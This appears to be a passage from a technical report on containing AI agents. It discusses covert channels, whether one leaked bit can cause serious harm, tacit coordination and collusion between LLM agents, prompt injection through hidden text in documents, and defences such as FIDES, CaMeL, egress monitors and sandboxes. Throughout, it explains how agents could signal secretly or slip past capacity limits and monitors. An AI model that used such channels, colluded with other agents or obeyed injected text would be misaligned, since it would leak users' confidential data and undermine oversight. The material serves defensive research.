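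Those who doubt that containment is enough by itself accept these measures but consider them insufficient. They require what Schroeder de Witt calls a harm-theoretic guarantee, a bound on the worst harm to the customer. A gain function is a step towards this because it weights information by its value to the observer. But the observer's gain can differ greatly from the victim's loss. The manager may gain very little by learning that the patient is ill, while the patient could lose her job.

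## Whether a single leaked bit can do serious harm

If the manager learns whether the patient is ill, at most one bit has leaked, but the patient could lose her job. People who warn about single bits may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that leaked bits eventually add up to a key or a file. The second is that one bit can be the whole secret, as it is for the patient. The third is that one bit can signal to waiting agents which plan to carry out, even if it reveals nothing confidential.

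### Slow channels add up

A channel of one bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, enough for 337 encryption keys of 256 bits each. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, allowed covert channels below that rate in most settings. The department considered channels above 100 bits per second too fast for a secure system, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It asked developers to provide a way to record the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second, and let them ignore slower ones.

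*Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, a US government guide from 1993, says that the two lower limits are "not justified based on any specific policy". They reflect a judgement about how much performance to give up, since closing or slowing a channel can also slow the computer. The guide uses two examples to show why one limit cannot suit every system.

In one example, a computer processes 10,000 satellite images of crops, each of about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak up to 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the guide calls a negligible threat. In the other, a computer generates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. Even 0.1 bits per second is too fast here, because a whole key would leak in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests 0.002 bits per second, so that a key takes at least eight hours to leak.

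Even that figure is too high, because after seven hours the channel could have carried about 50 of the 64 bits, and a computer could try the remaining 16,000 or so possibilities almost at once.

The old limits suit agents badly. The Orange Book did not ask developers to add channels together, although the guide says that anyone assessing a system in use should. A thousand copies of an agent, each with a channel of 0.1 bits per second, can together leak 100 bits per second, the rate the Orange Book classed as too high. Agents may also run for much longer than a login session. In three weeks, a single copy leaking 0.1 bits per second could pass on about 181,000 bits, or 708 keys of 256 bits.

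It makes more sense to start from the secret. If *n* copies all hold a secret of *S* bits that stays useful for *T* seconds, and each can send a different part of it, then each copy's channel has to stay below:

S ÷ (n × T) bits per second

For a thousand copies and a 256-bit key that lasts eight hours, the limit is one bit per copy every 31 hours. A careful firm would set it lower, since an attacker can guess the last few bits. Replacing the key every few minutes would allow a much higher limit, but it would not protect a diagnosis, which may stay sensitive for decades and takes one bit or less to state.

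The guide's rates are also based on a channel that somebody can keep using. The guide treats a single-use channel as a real threat only if it can carry a large volume of data.

### One bit as the whole secret

Schroeder de Witt starts the argument for strategic confinement from Lampson's bill. Suppose the bill comes from an old proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run. She can tell whether the amount is roughly plausible, but not whether it is exactly right. She also can't write the bill herself, which was Lampson's remedy. She can only limit the leak to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

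If the service and its owner can both reason and know many of the same things about the world, they will have Schelling points, which are options that stand out so clearly that people choose them without talking to each other. Two strangers told to meet at a London station tomorrow, with no time given, may well both turn up at noon. Similarly, a service that handles a customer's finances and an owner who lends money may both see "Is this customer likely to default on a loan?" as the obvious question. They don't need a message to agree on the question, so the bill has to carry only the yes-or-no answer.

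This can save a lot of capacity. The service would need ten bits to specify which of 1,024 possible questions it was answering, and one more to give a yes-or-no answer. Shared knowledge supplies the first ten bits, so they never pass through the channel and no limit on it can affect them.

The contract agent could end up in the same position. Suppose it writes to each supplier about renewal, and strict rules on wording leave it one bit of free choice per message. One supplier is deciding whether to demand a higher price. The forty contracts contain a great deal of information, but this supplier most wants to know whether the firm has a replacement ready. If the contract agent and the supplier's agent both recognise that this is the question, one bit is enough to answer it.

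Schroeder de Witt thinks trained models are especially prone to this problem. Nobody can fully specify what such a model will do, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channel. Most tasks also have many equally good solutions, and chance events in training help determine which one a model produces. An outsider who cannot repeat the training can check that a summary is good, but cannot tell why the model produced it instead of an equally good one.

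### A signal to act

One bit can also do harm without revealing a secret. In 1974, the economist Robert Aumann published the idea now called correlated equilibrium. A mediator sends each player a private recommendation, and no player can do better by ignoring it if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works similarly. A driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop, and a driver who sees red expects it to keep moving, so both do best by obeying.

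Schroeder de Witt infers from this that a very small signal can select one of many possible joint outcomes, including the worst one for the customer. A bank run is an example. Suppose a thousand agents each look after a £100 deposit at the same bank. If they all leave the money there, each deposit grows to £105. If they all withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its assets cheaply and each agent gets £70. An agent that stays while the rest withdraw gets nothing, and one that withdraws alone gets its £100 back.

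Each agent therefore does best by doing what the others do. If all of them expect the rest to follow a particular signal, one bit can move them from the good outcome to the bad one, at a total cost of £35,000. The signal could be a coin toss, which would contain no information about the bank or its customers, satisfy noninterference and leak zero bits.

So this danger belongs to containment in the broad sense, and limits on confidential information do not address it. A cap on how much agents can withdraw in an hour would help more than a narrower channel. The bit is also only a small part of the cause, because the agents would ignore it if they did not already share an expectation about what it means.

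### The doubling limit

The claim that one bit can be decisive seems to conflict with a theorem. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions and proved the upper bound that limited the manager's gain from one scheduling reply to a factor of 1.8. For any channel with two possible outputs, the probabilities that set this bound add up to at most 2, so one bit can at most double the observer's expected gain.

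One leaked bit can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one try from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, which is still hopeless. But if the secret is the answer to a yes/no question and both answers are equally likely, one bit can raise the chance of guessing it from one half to certainty. Under the theorem, the supplier could therefore learn everything it wanted to know from one bit.

The limit holds however the sender chooses what to reveal, and Schroeder de Witt accepts this. In their later paper, Alvim and colleagues prove that it also holds for any other secret, even if the observer knows how that secret relates to the data. For example, if the supplier knows how the firm's contracts relate to its merger plans, one bit about the contracts can at most double the supplier's expected gain from guessing about the merger.

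But the theorem holds only if the two outputs are everything the observer can see. If the agent can also stay silent, and the supplier notices, there are three outputs and the limit is threefold. The limit also applies only to a single use of the channel. Repeated uses multiply it, so twenty bits allow a factor of about a million.

The ordinary limit on leakage also assumes that the observer averages gains by weighting each outcome by its probability. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) extends the theory to observers who average differently, for whom leakage can exceed that limit. For example, one response from a password check doubles, on average, an attacker's chance of naming a random PIN, but for an attacker who cares only about the luckiest case, the chance rises to certainty.

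The most important condition for the supplier's case is that no guess can have a negative value. An attacker who guesses a password incorrectly may lose nothing, but a supplier that misjudges its customer can lose the contract.

### When a wrong guess is costly

Suppose the supplier will gain £100,000 by raising its price if the firm has no replacement. If the firm does have one, it will leave, and the supplier will lose £100,000. The supplier considers the two cases equally likely. Neither Alvim and colleagues nor Schroeder de Witt work through this example, but it follows from their definitions. In thousands of pounds, the expected gain from raising the price without any information is:

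½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0

With the bit, the supplier raises its price only when that is safe, and otherwise leaves it alone:

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

The supplier's best expected payoff rises from 0 to 50, which is more than double, but the doubling limit does not apply because one of the payoffs is negative. Adding 100 to every payoff would remove the negative value. The best expected payoff would then rise from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5, which is within the limit. Adding 1,000 instead would make it rise from 1,000 to 1,050, a factor of 1.05. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the factor depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, while the difference is always 50.

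Alvim and colleagues point out that when the gain function is measured in money, the difference is what an attacker can expect to earn from the leak, and the attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack. On these figures, the supplier would pay up to £50,000 for the bit.

The difference also has a limit, which grows with the stakes. For one yes/no fact, the limit is half the gap between the best and worst results of any single action. Raising the price can bring anything from −100 to 100, a gap of 200, so the bit could be worth up to 100. It is worth only 50 here because the supplier's other option, leaving the price alone, brings 0 whether the answer is yes or no.

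Alvim and colleagues also prove a theorem about channels placed one after another. It implies that, for a secret of any size, a message of *m* bits can add at most this fraction of the gap:

1 − 2⁻ᵐ

The limit on the gain is 50% for one bit, 75% for two and 99.9% for ten. A firm that cuts a channel from ten bits to one removes nine-tenths of its capacity but only about halves the limit.

Adding noise to the channel has a similar weakness. The table shows what happens if the supplier receives a signal that is right only some of the time.

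| Chance that the signal is right | Information it carries | Supplier's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | £0 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | £10,000 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | £25,000 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | £40,000 |
| 100% | 1 bit | £50,000 |

At 60% reliability the channel has lost 97% of its capacity, but the supplier can still expect a fifth of the money. If the supplier obtains about a hundred independent signals of this quality and follows the majority, it will be right about 98% of the time, and its expected gain will return to roughly £48,000.

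### When a capacity limit does bound harm

Schroeder de Witt does not claim that capacity limits are useless. To draw a conclusion about harm from such a limit, somebody must also establish at least one of three facts:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to recognise the same harmful question.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful question available to them, meaning the receiver's uncertainty about the answer in bits.

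A firm may be able to show that a sender is not strategic if the sender is a file converter with fixed rules. This is much harder to show for an agent built on a language model, because people use such agents partly because they can work out what others want. Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents improve, since planning, writing software and understanding people all help an agent to coordinate. Better monitors would also help the defender, but Schroeder de Witt argues that they mainly detect and narrow channels, which does not restore the link between a channel's capacity and the harm it can do.

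That seems too pessimistic about the defender. A capable monitor could also work out which questions would be most damaging to answer and keep the answers from the agent. If the contract agent never sees the replacement supplier's contract, it has much less to reveal about that contract, however well it coordinates with others.

It is often easy to keep capacity below the entropy of the harmful question when the harm is spread over many bits, as with the satellite images, where losing a few hardly matters. But the 1993 guide adds that the source of the images may be more secret than the images, and that separate, trusted software may have to process that information. A collection of about 21 billion bits can therefore contain one short fact that needs much stricter protection than the rest.

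The entropy requirement becomes very strict for rare conditions, which may also be the ones that people most want to hide. The manager's 10% estimate gave an entropy of 0.47 bits. An estimate of 1% would give 0.08 bits, and one in a thousand would give about 0.01.

Meeting the requirement would also not be enough to prevent harm. It stops the receiver from always learning the answer for certain, but the supplier profited from a signal that carried only 0.03 bits about a question with an entropy of one bit. Schroeder de Witt says that a security argument needs the three facts, but does not say that any of them is sufficient. The supplier example supports a stricter test that the note gives elsewhere, under which the channel must carry "almost no information" about the harmful question.

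### Is this only compression?

A critic could say that none of this is new. Shared knowledge works as a codebook that the sender and receiver had in advance, and any good codebook shortens messages. Lampson's problem already allowed a leaking program to use any code.

Schroeder de Witt agrees that shared knowledge acts as a codebook, but replies that the danger lies in what the agents choose to preserve. Ordinary compression is designed to keep as much of the data as possible, whereas a strategic agent can discard nearly all of it and keep the one answer that will do the most damage. According to the note, nothing makes a fixed program leak a customer's credit score rather than a random fragment of the record, so designers could assume that a small leak would usually be minor.

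The critic's case is stronger than this reply suggests. The owner of Lampson's service wanted the data, and a programmer who wanted to know about credit could have written the service to leak exactly that. A worst-case analysis in 1973 should therefore have allowed for the leak of a single well-chosen bit. Research on gain functions had also distinguished the amount of information from its value long before the note, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges.

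Agents change how much planning the leak requires. Lampson's programmer had to decide in advance what to look for, and the owner had to know how to read the bill. Two agents might work out what to look for and how to read the signal while doing the task, using a fact that nobody had thought to protect. In the usual theory of leakage, the analyst specifies what the observer values. With agents, the analyst may not know which question they will settle on, so a list of sensitive fields could easily omit the fact that answers it.

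### Experiments on coordination between models

Schroeder de Witt's note makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. It cites other people's experiments to support its assumptions and describes some of those experiments as preliminary. The least certain assumption is that a sender and receiver would settle on the same question without discussing it.

In the supplier example, suppose the two agents settle on the same question with probability *q*, and otherwise the signal is unrelated to replacements. If the supplier follows the signal either way, its expected gain is £50,000 × *q*. That is £45,000 if the agents agree nine times in ten, and £500 if they agree one time in a hundred.

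*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with each other and with people on tasks that include games where players win a prize only if their choices match. Schroeder de Witt cites it, along with similar studies, as evidence that models reliably converge on options that stand out, but adds that agreement on a workable scheme seems to depend on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. Matching choices in a game is also easier than finding the same damaging fact in a folder of contracts, because both players in the game know the goal.

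Hiding the signal makes coordination harder for most models. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), one copy of a model wrote a text containing a signal, and a separate copy had to recognise it without special training. Most models managed this to some degree when the sender could be obvious, although several failed consistently. When the sender had to avoid anything an ordinary reader would notice, most models did much worse. One frontier model remained nearly perfect, so the difficulty may not last. The senders had instructions to signal, so the experiment measures ability rather than inclination.

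The receiver's model also matters. The models in *For Your Eyes Only* coordinated better with copies of themselves than with models of a different design. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an earlier study by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents also coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. The contract agent should therefore be less dangerous if the supplier uses a different model. A firm can't count on this difference, because many companies buy their agents from the same few developers.

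There is also some evidence that agents may accept an invitation to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two agents playing a bluffing game called Liar's Bar adopted a secret communication channel that the researchers had offered them. They told each other their exact cards and made pacts against the other players. Their challenge rate fell from 0.976 before they had the channel to 0.307 afterwards. But because they were given the channel and exchanged about 60 plain-language messages per game, the result is weak evidence that agents would invent a one-bit signal on their own.

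*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* identifies the same gap in earlier research, which showed that agents can coordinate when somebody sets them up to do so. It also cites a warning by Lowe and colleagues that a signal can carry information about its sender without changing what the receiver does. A convincing test of strategic confinement would have to measure both the information in the signal and its effect on the receiver. It would give one agent confidential data and a one-bit channel, let the agents choose which question the bit answers, and check whether the receiver's decisions became more harmful.

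An attacker who can use prompt injection may not need any of these abilities. The supplier can use the hidden paragraph to ask a question and specify how the agent should signal the answer. The paragraph arrives with the contracts, so a limit on outgoing messages does not restrict it. Its instructions also replace the shared knowledge that two unprompted agents would need. The attack then depends on whether the agent follows the instructions and has seen the answer.

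## Limiting information flow inside an agent system

The supplier's hidden paragraph can steer the agent into an action nobody asked for, and it can make the agent include other suppliers' prices in a message. Information-flow control can address both problems. It attaches labels to data and blocks actions that would send the data where its label forbids. The checks run in ordinary code outside the model, so nothing the model writes can change them.

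### FIDES and its labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Every piece of data in it has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label can be a simple "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people who could read both sources may read it:

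(trusted, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (untrusted, {B, C, D}) = (untrusted, {B, C})

The planner, the model that chooses the next action, also has a label. This label combines the labels of everything in the planner's context, so a new document can make it more restrictive but never less. Everything the planner writes gets this label, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced a model's output.

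Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

1. Trusted action: the planner must have chosen the call in a trusted context.
2. Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

With only these parts, an agent that read one email from outside could do little else for the rest of its task. FIDES therefore hides data from the planner. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the planner's, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when the call runs. The planner can also send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. If the planner has to see the contents, it can open the variable, but the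 planner's label then becomes more restrictive.

The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a short list. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document influence an action while barring free text. An attacker may be able to flip the answer but cannot fit an instruction into one bit. However, two yes-or-no answers combined still carry the same yes-or-no label, so a planner that asks forty questions can take in forty bits under the label for a single bit. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their experiments.

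### The contract folder in FIDES

Suppose the firm labels the forty contracts as untrusted, and readable by the employee and the colleague in finance. The task could then run like this:

1. The employee's request arrives as trusted text, and the planner starts with a trusted label.
2. The planner opens the folder. The software stores the contracts in variables, and the planner sees forty names.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to list the renewal dates. That model reads every contract, including the hidden paragraph, and its list goes into a new variable with the same label as the contracts.
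4. The planner calls the email tool with the colleague's address and the name of the new variable. Its context is still trusted and the colleague is a permitted reader, so the call passes both rules.

The hidden paragraph can still put errors in the list, for instance by making the quarantined model output a wrong date, but it cannot change who receives the email.

Now suppose the planner opens the contracts itself. Its context becomes untrusted, and the paragraph leads it to try to email the prices to an outside address. FIDES blocks the call, which fails the first rule because untrusted text could have prompted it and the second because the outside address is not on the list of readers.

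Other cases depend on whether the firm requires both rules or accepts either one.

| What the planner has read | Recipient | Either rule is enough | Both rules required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | Finance colleague | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only the request | Outside address | Allowed | Blocked |
| The contracts | Finance colleague | Allowed | Blocked |
| The contracts | Outside address | Blocked | Blocked |

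The sample policy for chat messages in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, takes the lenient option and asks the user when a message fails both rules. This option assumes that a planner nobody has injected is doing what the user wants, as the second row of the table shows. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, that they trust the planner's model and treat only the data sources as hostile. The lenient option defends against prompt injection, but it does not contain a planner that misreads the request or has a goal of its own. To contain such a planner, the firm has to apply the reader rule to every outgoing call.

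Reader lists can also permit work that cruder rules forbid. Muruaga's gateway banned agents from reading confidential files and then contacting outsiders, and that ban had to be lifted before an agent could write to each supplier about its own terms. With FIDES, the firm could list each supplier as a reader of its own contract. The reader rule would then allow a letter to supplier 7 based only on contract 7, but block one that also drew on contract 12, which supplier 7 may not read.

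### CaMeL and its fixed plan

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the planner. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a value. The privileged model never sees that value, so the hidden paragraph can change a renewal date but cannot add a step to the plan.

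A correct plan can still use a false value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Anyone who can post in the channel could plant a different address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags before each tool call. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the planted address, but it would also block a genuine address from the channel.

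CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly when the planner needs to read something before it can decide what to do. A FIDES planner can open the variable and accept tighter restrictions. CaMeL's privileged model has finished its work by then, so CaMeL can handle only the cases for which that model wrote branches in advance.

CaMeL's protection also depends on the policies for each tool, so a missing or faulty policy leaves a gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as the way errors can redirect a program, make it hard to prove where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

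Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path through them against rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Others depend on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. Checking early avoids running a plan that would fail at its last step.

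### Labelling tools at a gateway

Labelling every piece of data takes a lot of work, so *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, labels the tools instead. In its system, SAMOS, a developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, high or low, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. A gateway between the agent and its tools keeps a running label for the session and refuses calls that would break the policy, without requiring changes to the agent.

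Ntousakis tested the design on a known attack against GitHub's tool server. An attacker posts an issue in a public code repository, asking for details of the owner's other projects. The owner's agent reads the issue, opens a private repository and copies what it finds into a public file. With SAMOS, reading the public issue marks the session as low, and the gateway then refuses to let the agent open the private repository.

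That stops the attack, but it would also stop an honest agent from reading a public bug report and then looking for the fault in private code. Microsoft's labels block a later step: the agent may read both the public report and the private repository, but after that it may not post anything publicly. Ntousakis suggests running public and private work in separate sessions.

One label for a whole tool is too coarse for the contract task. The gateway will block the summary to finance if the firm marks the email tool as low because it can reach outsiders, but will let the prices go to any address if the firm marks it as high. The firm would need two email tools, one of which could only send internally. Ntousakis proposes a similar split for tools that read both public and private repositories. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. Its evidence is a single case study, which doesn't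 measure how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would block.

### Who assigns the labels

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that the labels identified every field the attacks would use. Their results therefore show how well the rules work when the labels are right, whereas a firm would have to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

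Developers of real products have to guess which labels to apply. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels to GitHub's tool server, which mark content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. A similar rule would label the hidden paragraph in the contract folder as trusted, because the folder is private, even though it is full of text that suppliers wrote. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have forwarded it to others.

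Microsoft also offers a gateway for tools that supply no labels. For each tool, someone must describe its output, write a function that carries labels from input to output, and write or choose a policy. Flow control is available as an experimental option in GitHub's command-line coding agent, where it covers only some tools, and in Microsoft's framework for building agents. Microsoft has published the designs but no results from people using them.

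Policies also have to change with the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue and then to summarise the same issue. The second task doesn't need permission to write comments. Clearing the agent's context and choosing new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If a model chose the new permissions while it could still see the old context, an attacker's text in that context could influence the choice.

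### Labels that only rise

Microsoft gives an example of an agent handling the unanswered email in Alex's inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the label on anything it writes is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The rule stops the agent from sending Marco the figures, but it also stops the agent from sending either of them any other reply without asking Alex, even one unrelated to the figures. As an agent reads more, it can write to fewer people and eventually to nobody, which security researchers call label creep.

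Label creep is worse for agents than for most software because agents produce free text. A database can label each field separately, but as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a language model mixes all its inputs, so any sentence might draw on any document. Hidden variables help by keeping documents out of the planner's context. Costa and colleagues also describe an earlier method that several of them helped develop. It looks for a smaller set of messages that would have produced a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because it was generated without the other messages. FIDES does not use this method.

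An agent that starts each task with a fresh label avoids some of this creep, but it may also lose track of which data is untrusted. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows why that matters for an agent with a memory. On Monday the agent saves the details of an invoice, including an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice, and it follows a correct plan but sends the money to the attacker.

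Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. Like CaMeLoT, it checks the complete plan before running any tool. If the plan fails, SPA ends the task so that the planner cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Flow checks only slightly reduced how often later tasks retrieved a useful result that was in storage, from 95.4% to 89.9%, but they made those results harder to use.

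### Asking the user to make an exception

When a rule blocks a call, the system can ask a person to approve it. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can also ask the user to endorse a document, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But an endorsement covers all of the content, so an employee who endorsed the contract folder after a quick look would also endorse the hidden paragraph.

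Kolluri and colleagues decided against a matching option for declassification, which would let a user lift the restrictions on a secret document in one step. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so PRUDENTIA prompts the user separately for each message. This is safer, but it brings back some of the repeated prompting that tires users.

Their experiments assume that people approve harmless actions and stop those that come from an attack. Anthropic's study gives reason to doubt this, because most of its paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session. Fewer prompts should still help, because the testers refused less often as a session went on. Labels could also improve the prompts. A prompt that names the new recipient and the source of the data gives the employee more information than a request to approve an email.

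*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a software checker for when the labels don't settle whether a recipient may see the data. The checker receives every record that may have influenced the message, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. It could still misjudge whether a message reveals too much.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any given sequence of tool calls, what outsiders see cannot depend on data they are not allowed to read, but the agent can still use that data to choose which calls to make. If the contract agent looks up a supplier's website only when that supplier's contract is about to lapse, whoever runs the website can learn something from the visit, even if the request contains no confidential text.

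Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive. Once an agent had made a call that might read a secret, noninterference would in effect forbid any later call that outsiders can observe, so the contract agent could not use the web at all after opening the folder. Their guarantee does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

SPA covers more of these leaks. If a secret determines which branch of a plan runs, SPA takes that dependence into account when it checks the steps inside the branch. If SPA rejects a plan, it does so before any tool runs, so the rejection cannot depend on what the tools would have returned. This avoids the kind of leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, where a blocked action could itself reveal a bit. A plan could still leak information through how long it takes or by failing partway through.

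### A budget for outgoing messages

Another approach is to limit what a message can carry, regardless of what the agent has read. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor from Metere's employer, the security company Enclawed. It checks messages to approved destinations for hidden data, for example in invisible characters, extra spaces or the choice of synonyms.

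The monitor first removes features that have no legitimate use, such as invisible characters. Later stages can rewrite the wording and delay the message. The monitor also keeps a budget of bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry and deducts that amount from the budget. A string of *n* characters in base64, a common way of writing data as text, counts as up to 6*n* bits. Once the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels suspicious messages. At a refill rate of ten bits an hour, an agent that had used up the budget would need about 26 hours to send a 256-bit key.

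Metere tested the monitor by hiding random bits in messages and measuring how many a receiver could recover. With the default settings, the monitor removed an average of 60.2% of the text channels' capacity. It logged data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms and base64 but let it through, because the stages that could damage legitimate messages start out only logging. With every stage active, the measured capacity fell to zero. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it.

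The zero applies only to the methods Metere tried, and an agent might use another signal, such as which supplier it mentions first. The budget also covers hidden encodings but not the plain meaning of a sentence, so an email that states a price outright could use very little of it. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, which is enough to reveal a secret that is only one bit long.

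These limits can also make an agent less useful. Sending at a fixed pace makes users wait, and a harmless attachment can use up the budget. Metere did not test how many ordinary tasks an agent could still complete.

### How much useful work survives

The evidence on flow control is clearer. Costa and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. An agent without checks completed 84% of them on average across the benchmark's four settings, and 152 attacks succeeded against it in separate tests. With labels and checks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 42% of the tasks. FIDES, which adds hidden variables and the quarantined model, also stopped every attack and completed 50%.

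Hidden variables helped FIDES complete more tasks, but it still finished far fewer than the unprotected agent, partly because GPT-4o had difficulty with the extra machinery. Even with the checks turned off, FIDES scored about 24 percentage points below an ordinary agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that gap shrank to 6.3 points.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that an unprotected agent is the wrong comparison, because firms already make agents ask before they do anything consequential. They counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone, and how many approvals it needed over all the tasks it completed. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

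| Agent | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and checks, asks only when a rule fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, flow control makes agents more useful. PRUDENTIA does best because its planner has access to the labels and rules, and can look for a plan that the rules allow. Flow control will save some staff time at a firm where people now approve every action, but at a firm that now lets its agents act freely, the agents will complete fewer tasks.

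Stricter integrity rules reduce task completion more. Girrens and Wang found that SPA's flow checks cut successful attacks to zero on AgentDojo, but also cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On linked tasks that reused earlier results, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside information to decide on a sensitive action, which the rules forbid.

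Better models will recover only some of this work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed the plan, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planner could often fix that. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan. A stronger planner might find a permitted route for some of those, as PRUDENTIA does, but not if every route depends on untrusted text.

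There is little evidence on how much extra time and computation these controls require. Costa and colleagues say that calls to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens, but give no figures. Kolluri and colleagues counted turns on WASP, a benchmark where agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit. PRUDENTIA averaged between 5.6 and 8.5 turns, depending on the site and model, and an ordinary agent averaged between 5.5 and 8.6. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and resisted every attack, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read what strangers had written.

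The practicality of strict rules depends on how often an agent must choose its actions from text it cannot trust. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of the AgentDojo tasks as requiring this, but the share varies from 5% in the office setting to 44% in banking, where an agent may have to read a bill before paying it. An agent can summarise the forty renewal dates under strict rules, because the planner knows what to do before it opens a contract. If the employee instead asks the agent to renew every contract whose terms look reasonable, the suppliers' words have to influence what it signs. The firm must then accept that influence, narrow it to a few restricted answers, or have somebody read the contracts.

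## How sandboxes and network limits are built, and whether they have held

Flow control only works on actions that pass through its checks. FIDES checks each tool call, but if the contract agent could run its own programs on an ordinary computer, one of them could open a file or contact a website without being checked. A sandbox has to close those other routes. In 2026, AI developers and testers published an unusual number of accounts of sandboxes and network limits that failed to close them.

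### Five layers

Suppose the agent writes a short program to pull the renewal dates from the forty contracts. The firm can limit that program in up to five ways.

| Layer | How it works | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The operating system gives the program a list of permitted files and connections | Changing files elsewhere on the computer, or using the network | A gap in the list, or a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system |
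| Container | The program gets its own set of files and processes | Reaching other programs' files | A flaw in the kernel, which the container still shares with the rest of the machine |
| Virtual machine | Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel | Taking over the real computer, even after taking over the imitation | A flaw in the hypervisor, or damage to any folder the firm shares with the machine |
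| Network allowlist | A filter passes traffic only to approved destinations | Contacting any other address | Misuse of an approved destination |
| Credentials kept outside | Separate software holds the passwords and tokens | Stealing or leaking them | Harmful requests that the software allows |

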